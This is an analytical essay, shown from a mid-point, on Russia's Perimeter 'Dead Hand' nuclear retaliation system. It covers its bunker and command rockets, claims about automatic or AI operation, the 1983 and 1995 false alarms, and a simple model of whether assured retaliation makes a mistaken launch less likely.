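Putin had made a similar disclosure six years earlier, in November 2020. He told military and defence industry officials that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling the strategic nuclear forces was nearly complete, but did not say where it was, The Moscow Times reported in *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020). He also said that command systems had to keep working even after a nuclear strike, and urged the officials to keep upgrading them however modern they already were.

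The facility was probably Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Danish outlet Danwatch searched millions of military procurement documents for its report on the site, *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an investigative group, published their own accounts. In *Russia Has Modernised Its "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Marina Yesina writes that the documents showed large quantities of building materials going to the site between 2018 and 2024.

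The Dossier Center also found a poster with a history of the military unit that runs the post. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) includes a translation of the poster, which supports the link with Putin's remark. Planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980, and showed that antennas buried deep underground could work. In 1981 surveyors measured the conductivity of the rock and confirmed that radio waves would pass through it. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to the present day.

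That history casts doubt on the word "reactivated" in Danwatch's headline. Podvig objects that Russia cannot reactivate what it never deactivated, and he sees no evidence that the upgrade changed the bunker's function. He also considers Perimeter only one of many channels for a launch order, and Object 1335 one of several reserve command posts, some of them airborne. A stronger bunker therefore makes it more likely that somebody survives to use Perimeter, but does not necessarily change the command rockets or the rules for launching them.

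Experts give different explanations for Russia's heavy spending on the site. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar whom Yesina quotes, thinks Russia worries about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, told the journalists that the Russians were protecting the site against every kind of attack at a time when the United States was using bunker-busting bombs in Iran. But American bunker-busters first struck Iran in June 2025, after the deliveries in the procurement records, so they could explain only later work. Podvig considers a survivable command system a normal part of running a nuclear force and rejects the idea that it reflects paranoia. Lewis's and Podvig's views are compatible, because a state can take a routine precaution with a particular enemy in mind.

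### Newer rockets and shorter chains

Russia has also worked on the command rockets. The first type stood in a silo. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) lists the mobile types that followed: Gorn, built on the medium-range Pioneer missile, and Sirena, built on the intercontinental Topol. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin who founded the Dossier Center, has an interest in alarming readers but no obvious reason to invent missile names. A further type, Sirena-M, uses the newer Yars missile. Delivery was planned for 2025, but this does not show that the rocket entered service.

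Mobile rockets are harder for an attacker to find. Russia could not have kept Gorn on its original missile, the Pioneer, in any case, because the INF Treaty eliminated that missile. Podvig writes that the system originally sent its orders directly to silos, and that later versions added mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

The ordinary command network has changed too. In December 2014 Russia opened a National Defence Command and Control Centre. Ryabikhin reports that one of its three sections manages nuclear use on the leadership's decision. The Yars missiles came with a fourth generation of automated command equipment. The fifth generation is meant to send orders straight to the launchers, but it can assign targets in flight only to modern missiles such as Topol-M, Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava. It is not publicly known how much of this equipment is now in service.

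Direct links save time and depend on fewer command posts surviving, but they bypass people who might catch a mistaken order. This reduces human control in everyday operations as well as in the extreme case Perimeter is meant for.

### An automatic mode, and the question of AI

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, recently claimed in the newspaper *Veteran Missileman* that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. He helped develop the original Perimeter system and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. According to Khodorkovsky, a person in the bunker still makes the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode the sequence can run without a person once the leadership has selected that mode and the conditions are met.

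Khalin had excellent access, but he was writing for fellow veterans and with evident pride. The equipment's capabilities also do not show which mode the General Staff intends to use.

Podvig replies that the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s. If he is right, Soviet engineers did leave a way to bypass the bunker crew, a possibility the retired insiders' testimony had left open. As evidence that nobody used it, he cites a Soviet memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department, who complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under that proposal, the leaders would switch to automatic mode only when nuclear war seemed imminent, and would officially notify the adversary. The memorandum is good evidence that the automatic mode was not in use, but weaker evidence that the equipment existed, because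 officials also write proposals for things that nobody has built.

Commentators also disagree about how much it matters whether a person or an automatic circuit triggers the launch. Khodorkovsky calls the difference "enormous" because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Podvig doubts that the difference is large at a reserve command post. If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, he asks, does it matter whether an officer turns the key or the signal goes straight to the circuit?

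Podvig is mostly right about an officer who follows procedure. But even without contact with Moscow, an officer might still reach another command post and learn that nothing has exploded there, whereas the circuit would not make that check. This is a small safeguard, but it is the only one left at this point in the sequence.

Neither mode requires artificial intelligence, which now usually means software that has learned from data how to classify or predict. Press accounts often confuse AI with ordinary automation. Ryabikhin names no official or developer behind the unconfirmed report of AI software in Perimeter's central complex. Khalin's claim concerns automatic operation, not AI. There is no solid public evidence that Russia has added AI to Perimeter, but given the secrecy, this does not prove that it hasn't.

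The documented programmes are less exotic. Ryabikhin describes plans to modernise the early-warning command posts with "new information technologies", which could mean anything from faster computers to machine learning. In *Advanced military technology in Russia*, Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) write that Moscow's work on military AI focuses on disrupting and destroying an adversary's command systems and gaining an information advantage early in a war. An ambition to attack other countries' networks doesn't show that Russia wants AI to run its own nuclear forces, and the summary doesn't cover what Russia has done since 2021.

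Podvig thinks the automation to worry about comes earlier in the chain, where Russian equipment assesses warning data and where the leadership issues the preliminary command. Much of this automation is old. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites planned a visual channel alongside the automatic one so that an operator could judge the missile situation, but they later eliminated the visual channel. The algorithms rely on models of what an enemy might do, and Ryabikhin concedes that nobody can foresee and program in every natural event, provocation or operator's mistake. Machine learning would not obviously solve this, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

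An AI system that sorted warning data would probably influence a nuclear decision more than an AI system inside Perimeter would. The warning system would shape what the president believed while he was still alive to act on it, and a person would formally remain in the loop.

### Medvedev's "Dead Hand" and Trump's submarines

For most of its history, Perimeter mainly interested specialists. In the summer of 2025, it became part of a public quarrel between US President Donald Trump and former Russian President Dmitry Medvedev.

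Donald Trump had demanded that Russia end its war against Ukraine within 10 days. Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012 and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, called the ultimatum a "step towards war" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped*, 2025). Trump then called Medvedev a "failed former President" and told him to "watch his words" (Meduza, 2025).

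On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram that if a former president's words could make Trump so nervous, Russia was doing everything right. According to the German broadcaster DW, he added that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be".

The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements "are more than just that". He did not say where they were going, or whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, as bne IntelliNews noted in *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev*. On 3 August he told journalists that the submarines were already where they were supposed to be, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that was openly pleased by Moscow's discomfort.

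The Kremlin waited until Monday, 4 August, to respond, when its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for "the utmost restraint" in nuclear rhetoric, The Moscow Times reported in *Kremlin Calls for Restraint After Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines* (2025). He said that American submarines are always on combat duty and that Russia did not want to be drawn into such polemics, Mazurenko (2025) reported in *Kremlin spokesman says Russia is "very cautious" about nuclear weapons statements*. He saw no escalation, only an emotional reaction, according to blue News (2025). Medvedev, who usually posts often, had stopped posting on Telegram after 31 July, Charter 97 observed in *Trump Shocked The Kremlin With His Decision To Send Nuclear Subs* (2025). It is not known whether anyone had told him to stop.

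### What a threat can do when nobody can see the system

Medvedev's threat made little sense as an answer to Trump's ultimatum. Perimeter is for use after a nuclear attack, which Trump was not threatening, and he could enforce a deadline over Ukraine in many ways that would give Russia no reason to use it. Medvedev may have wanted only to bring up nuclear war, which he could do by mentioning a well-known nuclear system.

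Perimeter's secrecy made Medvedev's threat harder to use as a signal. An adversary can see bombers move to new bases and later return, but nobody outside Russia can tell whether the leadership has switched Perimeter on. Medvedev's words were therefore indistinguishable from bluster, and he gave no sign that the system's status had changed. Trump's submarine order was similarly hard to verify because the submarines' positions were secret. This let Peskov treat the order as routine, so Moscow did not have to answer with a deployment of its own.

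Secrecy is less of a handicap against the attack that Perimeter is meant to deter. A reasonable suspicion that the rockets would work is enough to discourage an American planner considering a decapitating strike, even one who doesn't know their frequencies or where they are hidden. Karakaev's brief confirmation probably did more to create that suspicion than Medvedev's post. Under the Soviet proposal for automatic retaliation, Moscow would have gone further and officially told the adversary at the moment the system changed modes. Medvedev gave no such notice, and within four days the Kremlin's spokesman was calling for calm.

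Such threats can also backfire. Yesin had already said in a public interview that Perimeter might have few missiles left to command, and concluded that Russia might need to strike first. An American official who remembered that interview could take Medvedev's boast as a reminder that some Russian generals doubt they can safely wait before striking.

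## The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

Perimeter would act only after a nuclear attack, but the two best-known Russian false alarms arose at the warning stage, when computers and officers have to work out whether a signal is a missile. The signal was probably sunlight in September 1983, and it was a research rocket in January 1995. People eventually judged both signals correctly, but how much depended on their judgment is disputed.

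### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites. An alarm went off, and the system showed one American missile launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, traced the error to an unlucky alignment that night of the sun, the Oko satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Oko satellites watched the American missile fields from high above northern Europe, at such a shallow angle that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a lot of air, which should have absorbed most of it at the infrared wavelengths the sensors used. But high clouds over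 Malmstrom had little air above them to dim the light, and could have reflected the sun into the sensor like mirrors. The computer would have counted more launches as one cloud after another caught the light.

This reconstruction is presented as a guess, but a later Soviet change supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic to view the same missile fields from a second angle, so that the sun could not dazzle the sensors at both angles at once.

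Petrov knew none of this. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system was technically capable of such certainty. Chatham House, a London research institute whose account of the night relies mainly on interviews with him, says he had spent weeks debugging the main computer and was on shift only because a colleague was ill. He also believed that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, so five missiles made no sense as an opening attack. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. He told the BBC in 2013 that he only had to reach for the phone but "couldn't move", according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

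Another reason, according to Physics Today, was that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. This can't have helped much at first, because radars detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes later than a satellite does. They would have shown nothing at the start of a real attack either.

Petrov called the command centre above him and reported a false alarm. His job was to assess the satellite data and pass on his view, and he had no authority to launch anything. He also could not keep the alarm to himself, because it had probably gone up the chain of command automatically. He remembered superiors ringing him for more information. He was therefore at most on the loop.

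In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig, who runs the blog Russian strategic nuclear forces, disputes the popular story that Petrov saved the world. At least three command centres stood between Petrov and a decision. Even if all three had believed the alarm, Podvig argues, the most drastic step open to the leadership was the preliminary command, after which the forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and none would have occurred.

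Chatham House agrees that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning alone, but also says the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the waiting rule was in force, a false alarm alone could not have caused a launch, whatever Petrov reported. War would have required a leader to break the rule, or a second mistake after the preliminary command.

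Podvig's claim that someone higher up would certainly have recognised the error is less convincing. The officers above Petrov were looking at the same satellite data, in a month when Soviet commanders were already expecting the worst. But even if nobody had recognised the error, it would have become clear in time, because phantom missiles don't show up on radar or explode. Petrov may have prevented a preliminary command during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that Petrov didn't know either.

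His superiors investigated his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame human error for faults in equipment that had been rushed into service. He later said that if he had been decorated, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers. An officer who sees a colleague treated this way has a reason not to overrule the computer next time.

Petrov's case also does not show that a person in the loop makes a system safe. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, Soviet air defences lost track of an American reconnaissance plane and picked up a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. The fighter pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, but the controllers on the ground did not reconsider and ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died. People were in the loop at every stage, under the same political strain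 as Petrov, and they accepted the wrong identification. The air defence officers also had authority to shoot, whereas an error by Petrov would still have had to get past several other people.

### A rocket to study the northern lights

Before the second incident, the Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent a letter on 21 December 1994 informing embassies in Oslo that scientists would launch three rockets from the island of Andøya between 15 January and 10 February. The letter, which Podvig published on Russian strategic nuclear forces (2005), lists the largest as a four-stage Black Brant XII and gives the coordinates where each stage should fall. The ministry could not give an exact date because the launch depended on scientific conditions, but it said the launch would take place between 5 a.m. and noon local time.

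The warning apparently never helped the Russian radar crews. In a Washington Post article that Senator Pat Roberts (1998) had printed with his speech *NATO Expansion*, David Hoffman reported that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Podvig suggests instead that it may have been registered properly, but that nobody noticed this rocket would be bigger than any previously launched from Andøya. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets by then, so another notice may have seemed routine.

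The rocket lifted off around dawn on 25 January 1995, and its fourth stage burned out 93 seconds later. When it came into view of Russian radars, its speed and altitude resembled those of a Trident, the American submarine missile. Forden and colleagues found that the burnt-out third stage also coasted up behind the rocket at about the same distance as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and that the nose cone came off at a height and speed similar to a Trident's. They consider it nearly certain that these similarities set off an automatic alarm.

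Although the lone rocket was flying north, away from Russia, it could still look like the beginning of a war. Its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow, and Russian planners feared that a single warhead exploding high up there could blind their radars before the main attack.

Hoffman gives the fullest account of the next few minutes, relying heavily on Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Cheget, the president's nuclear briefcase. The radar operators could expect a reprimand for a false alarm, but they also remembered 1987, when a German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed by Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. It could have reached the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The general on duty passed the alert up rather than risk being blamed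 for a disaster. The alert reached the briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who conferred by telephone while following the rocket on their terminals.

Hoffman estimates that a Russian president who wanted to launch before impact had about eight minutes to decide. Forden and colleagues cite reports that the leaders tracked the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. By these figures, their deliberation took about all the time available.

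Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". PBS Frontline's *a close call* likewise ranks it among the most frightening moments since the Cuban missile crisis, though it says the trajectory seemed to lead towards Moscow, which does not fit the rocket's northward path. The better argument for alarm is that Russia's satellites watched the American missile fields and could show that nothing had taken off there, but could not detect Tridents launched from the oceans. Forden and colleagues calculated that a Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radars first detected it, and that one from the Pacific could have arrived with no warning.

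Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that morning. In an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), he said it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army and stopped there. He finds it "quite plausible" that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He bases this partly on what people with knowledge of the system told him and partly on the system's design, which was not meant to launch anything in response to one missile. His account differs from the article he wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000, which stated that Yeltsin was directly involved.

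Yeltsin and the officers who ran the warning system both had motives to stage the alert, though that does not prove that anyone did. The war in Chechnya was going badly when Yeltsin announced that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, and within two days of the launch the newspaper Kommersant suggested that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's power. The officers had an interest in looking indispensable because the missile forces were trying to take over the warning system. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the system had activated automatically all the way up to the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch crews.

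Accounts also differ on what the forces did. Bruce Blair said a signal went out to raise their readiness. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, writes in its history of the incident that submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of" alert, but not a full strategic one.

It is still unsettled whether the briefcase was open on 25 January. Devyanin's testimony is not decisive, because he certainly knew how an alert would travel through his equipment, but that does not show that he watched this one do so. Podvig has the better case on the danger of a launch, since even in Hoffman's version nobody gave a preliminary command. If the alert did reach the president, the incident is evidence that three leaders could wait while they had incomplete information, in a year when relations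 with Washington were friendly. If it did not, lower-ranking officers settled the matter, and the incident is not evidence of how a president behaves with only minutes to decide.

Perimeter played no part in either incident. It had not yet entered service in 1983. In 1995 nothing had exploded and Moscow's communications links were working, so the conditions for handing authority to the bunker crew were not met.

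### How much an officer can see in 2026

Nobody outside Russia can calculate how often its warning system errs, because Russia has not published a full count of alarms or the years they cover. Any estimate of whether Perimeter makes a mistaken launch less likely therefore has to assume an error rate. The 1983 and 1995 alarms are known because a retired general mentioned one in his memoirs and a president boasted about the other. Podvig writes that false alarms "happened all the time", and that the Soviet Union apparently had an accident like the American one of November 1979, in which a training tape simulating a massive attack ended up in a live warning computer.

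The American accident ended when officials looked at the raw satellite data and saw no launches. In such a moment, a person most needs a second, independent source, and Russia's supply of these has been unsteady. Its last Oko satellites failed in the autumn of 2014, and it had no warning satellites for about a year, until the first new Tundra satellite was launched in November 2015.

The Tundra fleet's condition is hard to judge from outside. On 28 December 2025, Podvig reported in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one satellite still worked, down from three in March, because the others had stopped making regular orbit corrections. Four days later he partly withdrew this in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). The astronomer Jonathan McDowell had pointed out that four satellites were still reaching the high points of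 their orbits over nearly the same longitudes. Scott Tilley, who tracks satellites by their radio signals, had picked up normal transmissions and noticed that all four had begun drifting west together around September 2025, which looked more like a planned move than four breakdowns. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still thought the fleet looked unhealthy. He expected its condition to become clearer within months, but as of early December 2026 the blog's archive listed no later post about the satellites.

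If all four Tundra satellites work, they can probably watch every likely launch area around the clock, according to the blog's overview *Early warning*, though reliable detection would take the planned fleet of ten. RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the Russian space programme, describes reports that a Tundra satellite can follow a missile towards its target. Dvorkin said in 2015 that only radars could do this. The ability would make the satellites more useful than their predecessors, because an officer could compare their trajectory for a missile with the radar's. But the new satellites look down at the Earth, so they have to pick out a missile against sunlit cloud, a background the Oko design tried to avoid.

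Radars matter more to Russia than satellites do, and the condition of some of them is also uncertain. Ukrainian drones struck the station at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both of its radars. In *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026), published in August, Podvig writes that nobody knows whether they are working again, although his overview still lists them as operational. Reports described an attack on the radar at Orsk three days after the Armavir strike, with unclear results. At Olenegorsk, the northern station that Chatham House credits with spotting the Norwegian rocket, it is uncertain whether the old radar still runs or the new one has started operating.

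The strikes continued in November 2026, when Ukrainian military intelligence hit a different type of radar, an MRIK-VKO in the Smolensk region that is not among the early-warning stations on Podvig's list. According to Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026), Russian troops had turned the radar towards Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles and built a protective cover around it.

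Podvig does not think the loss of satellites is necessarily alarming, because Russia never relied on them as heavily as the United States does. This is reassuring about a deliberate decision to retaliate, which can wait until warheads have exploded, but less so about the officer on duty, who may see an attack on one sensor and have no second one to check it against.

Russia can also misread damage to its radars as a warning of nuclear attack. Ryabikhin was relieved that Russia had rejected a proposal for its military doctrine to treat an attack on the early-warning system as a sign of a coming nuclear strike. But the 2024 nuclear doctrine allows the president to consider nuclear use after an attack on military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response, and a warning radar could qualify. Russia did not respond to the Armavir strike with nuclear weapons, and the war with Ukraine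 gave its officers an obvious explanation for the damage. In a crisis with the United States, a radar that suddenly stopped working could look like the blinding attack they had feared in 1995.

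## Whether assured retaliation makes a mistaken launch less likely

A president who loses contact with a radar, or sees one unexplained missile, may have only minutes to decide whether a war has begun. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter in the 1980s, argued that the system made a mistaken launch less likely in those minutes. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait out an uncertain warning without giving up the chance to hit back.

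The logic is sound, but assured retaliation may not make a mistaken launch less likely overall. That depends mainly on whether leaders would trust the system and how often the system itself would cause an accident.

### A system to calm its owners

Yarynich gave the fullest version of his argument to Nicholas Thompson, an editor at Wired, telling him that Perimeter exists "to avoid a tragic mistake." Thompson reported in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) that after the Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany, Soviet planners assumed they would have 10 to 15 minutes between a radar alarm and the first impact. A faulty radar, a flock of geese or a misread American exercise could set off such an alarm. With Perimeter available, the leaders could switch it on and wait. If the alarm was false, nothing would explode and they could stand the system down. If missiles were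 coming, the explosions would confirm the attack, and a nuclear explosion at home is far easier to confirm than a launch on another continent.

Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson much the same. He said Perimeter was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who could be sure of revenge whatever happened. On this view, the Soviet Union built the system largely to restrain its own side.

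This idea predates Perimeter. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), the American strategist Thomas Schelling wanted forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever there was a warning. He thought the most important requirement was that they could survive an attack. Perimeter extended this reasoning to the launch order, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can launch them.

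This account of Perimeter's purpose warrants caution. Yarynich was proud of the system, and other insiders remembered different worries, above all that orders would not get through. The builders may have noticed only later that Perimeter could also calm the leadership. Thompson writes that Perimeter filled its self-deterring role well during the tensest days of the Cold War, but it entered service only in 1985, after the alarms and deployments of 1983. Nobody has described a case in which a Soviet leader held back because Perimeter was on.

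### The decision in numbers

Suppose a leader receives a warning and thinks the attack is real with probability *p*. If it is real and he waits, there is a chance *q* that he loses the ability to retaliate. He values retaliating against a real attack at *R* and avoiding a launch on a false alarm at *C*, on the same scale. Assume that launching early would not reduce the damage to his own country.

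Launching at once is then worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting is worth *p*(1 − *q*)*R*, because he can still retaliate if the attack is real and his forces and command links survive. He launches if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qR*)

The right-hand side is his threshold, which is how certain he must be that an attack is real before he launches. With *C* = 100 and *R* = 50, the threshold is 100/140, or about 0.71, if he would probably lose the ability to retaliate by waiting (*q* = 0.8). If Perimeter cuts *q* to 0.1, the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 0.95. If he considers a warning 80 percent likely to be real, he would launch in the first case and wait in the second.

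These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how a Soviet or Russian leader would weigh revenge against a catastrophic mistake. But the formula also shows which leaders the system would affect most. The table keeps *C* at 100 and varies the value of retaliation. The middle column is for a leader who gives Perimeter only an even chance of working, so his *q* falls halfway, to 0.45.

| Value the leader puts on retaliating | Threshold without Perimeter (*q* = 0.8) | Threshold if he half trusts it (*q* = 0.45) | Threshold if he trusts it (*q* = 0.1) |
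|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*R* = 5) | 0.96 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| Medium (*R* = 50) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| High (*R* = 500) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

A leader who cares little about revenge would hardly ever launch on a warning, with or without Perimeter. The system could greatly change the behaviour of the leader in the bottom row, Zheleznyakov's hothead. At the 50/50 odds that Petrov later gave the 1983 alarm, he would launch without Perimeter but wait if he trusted it to retaliate. Khrushchev and Brezhnev, who by one insider's account were reluctant to take responsibility for launching, may have been closer to the top row.

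A high threshold also helps because *p* is hard to estimate. RAND, an American research institute, describes a case in which a Russian satellite detects flares in the United States that could be missile launches, fires at oil or gas facilities, or sunlight on high clouds. Debris then hits the satellite and it goes silent, so its operators wonder about sabotage too. No one could estimate *p* reliably from this evidence, and a leader who needs 95 percent certainty before launching has more room for error than one who needs 71 percent.

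### The accidents that the system adds

Perimeter could also start a war by mistake. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis is 0.001 without Perimeter, and the system's calming effect cuts this to 0.0002. Perimeter then makes a mistaken launch less likely overall only if its own chance of launching by accident is below the difference, 0.0008 per crisis. These figures are also illustrative, and the comparison depends most on the risk of an accidental launch by Perimeter. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that this risk "is impossible to know", although he thought it clearly rises in a nuclear crisis.

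Perimeter is supposed to be off in normal times, so its accident risk and its benefit both arise during crises. Switching it on does not itself launch anything, so leaders might do so at every worrying alarm. If they activated it four times in one crisis, the accident risk of each activation would have to be below 0.0002 for the system to be worth having.

Thompson raised the usual objection with Yarynich, asking what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together caused the system to register a war that had not begun. Yarynich answered that a person would still be in the bunker, and stressed that the crew "can" launch. But when Thompson asked whether he would launch himself, Yarynich said he could not tell. If a man who helped build the system cannot predict his own choice, it is hard to count on the crew's restraint.

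The better defence of Perimeter is that an accident needs two failures at once, a false reading of nuclear explosions and a break in the links to the General Staff. If the false reading had a one in 1,000 chance per crisis, the break had a one in 100 chance, and the two were unrelated, both would happen in one crisis out of 100,000. That is far below the limit even if the crew always obeyed. But a single event could cause both failures, such as an earthquake that shakes sensors and cuts cables. If whatever fooled the sensors nearly always broke the links as well, the risk would rise to about one in 1,000, and Perimeter would do more harm than good.

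In 2016, RAND named three main routes to an unintended nuclear war: an early-warning false alarm, the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia, and the "Dead Hand" falsely indicating an attack. RAND described the "Dead Hand" as an automated system that permits launch without oversight by national leaders, which fits the version without a crew better than the one that probably entered service.

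The starting figure of 0.001 is also debatable. If Podvig is right that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching, launches on a false warning would have been rare even without Perimeter, so it would have had fewer to prevent. A defender could reply that leaders will wait only if they are confident they can retaliate afterwards. That is plausible, though the Soviet Union adopted the rule of waiting more than a decade before Perimeter entered service.

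### How leaders and enemies might react

In the formula, *q* is how much the leader trusts the system, and he may not believe the engineers. No one can test the whole system under nuclear attack, and a president who took seriously General Yesin's warning that Perimeter might have few missiles left to command would have had another reason to doubt it. In the middle column of the table, half-trust moves the medium leader from 0.71 to 0.82, nearly half of the possible improvement, but it moves the hothead only from 0.20 to 0.31. The hothead, who most needs calming, has to trust the system almost completely before it makes much difference to him.

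A leader who trusts that retaliation is assured might press harder in a confrontation because he feels safe from a decapitating strike. There is some evidence that automation would help him. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) gave British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO against certain kinds of military help. Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned warnings: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

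Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation further increased the threats' credibility or effectiveness in all three studies, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They reason that a human leader might back down from an irrational act, while a computer would carry it out unless someone had programmed it not to. Like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, a leader who automates a threat makes it harder to back down.

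The public also thought that automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. The MPs did not, which is a little alarming because politicians would make the decisions. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament than ambiguous threats did, so they could hurt the threatening state in the long run.

This shows that an owner could gain from automation by frightening others with it, which is the opposite of Yarynich's use, but it doesn't show that Perimeter emboldened anybody. The respondents were the targets of a threat, and the imagined system would act when NATO crossed a line, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. Even a few more confrontations would reduce any safety benefit from Perimeter. If it cut the risk of a mistaken launch from 0.001 to 0.0002 per crisis but added 0.0003 of its own, the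 total would be 0.0005, half the original risk. The benefit would disappear if its owner then got into twice as many crises.

An adversary might also mistake the precaution for preparation to attack. In Blair's account, the General Staff activates the system by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. A state preparing to strike first would also have to send out codes, so an analyst who noticed the message would have no obvious way to tell that Moscow meant only to wait. American planners had an option to attack on warning of Soviet preparations.

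The formula leaves out the possibility that the attack is real but small. An informed president could answer a single nuclear explosion with one weapon or with none. But if the explosion also broke the links to Moscow, Perimeter, as Blair describes it, would order a massive salvo, which would be a disastrous mistake even though the warning was correct.

A conventional strike could also be mistaken for a nuclear one. Heavy bombs shake the ground and raise the air pressure, and a hit on a reactor could release radiation. There would be no nuclear flash, but that would prevent the mistake only if the equipment requires a flash to register a nuclear attack.

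In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined a computer that would destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, with no means of stopping it. He objected that such a machine would provoke others and that nobody could control it well enough, in a passage a magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Perimeter is much less drastic, with an off switch and probably a crew. But once the crew has launched the command rockets, there is no known way to keep the response small.

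### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but does not announce it in time to deter an attack. The real Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter either. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading Soviet arms negotiator of the period. American intelligence tracked the two missiles in the November 1984 test, but Blair writes that the launches seemed unremarkable at the time.

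Perimeter could not deter the United States if the United States didn't know about it. Yarynich told David Hoffman that keeping the system secret was "utter stupidity", according to the obituary in West Hawaii Today. Thompson offers two explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet military feared that the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter if it knew about it. And if the system was mainly meant to steady Soviet leaders, only they had to know about it.

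The second explanation is correct but incomplete. The formula does not depend on what the enemy knows, so a secret Perimeter raises the leader's threshold as much as a public one. But a secret system cannot calm a hothead who has not heard of it. If Moscow had told Washington that killing the Soviet leaders would not prevent retaliation, a surprise attack would also have made less sense. A Soviet leader looking at a strange radar signal would then have had better reason to think it false, so publicity lowers *p* as well as *q*.

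The United States more sensibly told the Soviet Union about its own precautions. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an airborne command post, known as Looking Glass, constantly in the air with the means to order a launch. A state can announce that a system exists without revealing the frequencies or locations an enemy would need to disable it. Perhaps the Soviet military doubted that it could announce its own system without revealing such details.

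### An American "dead hand"

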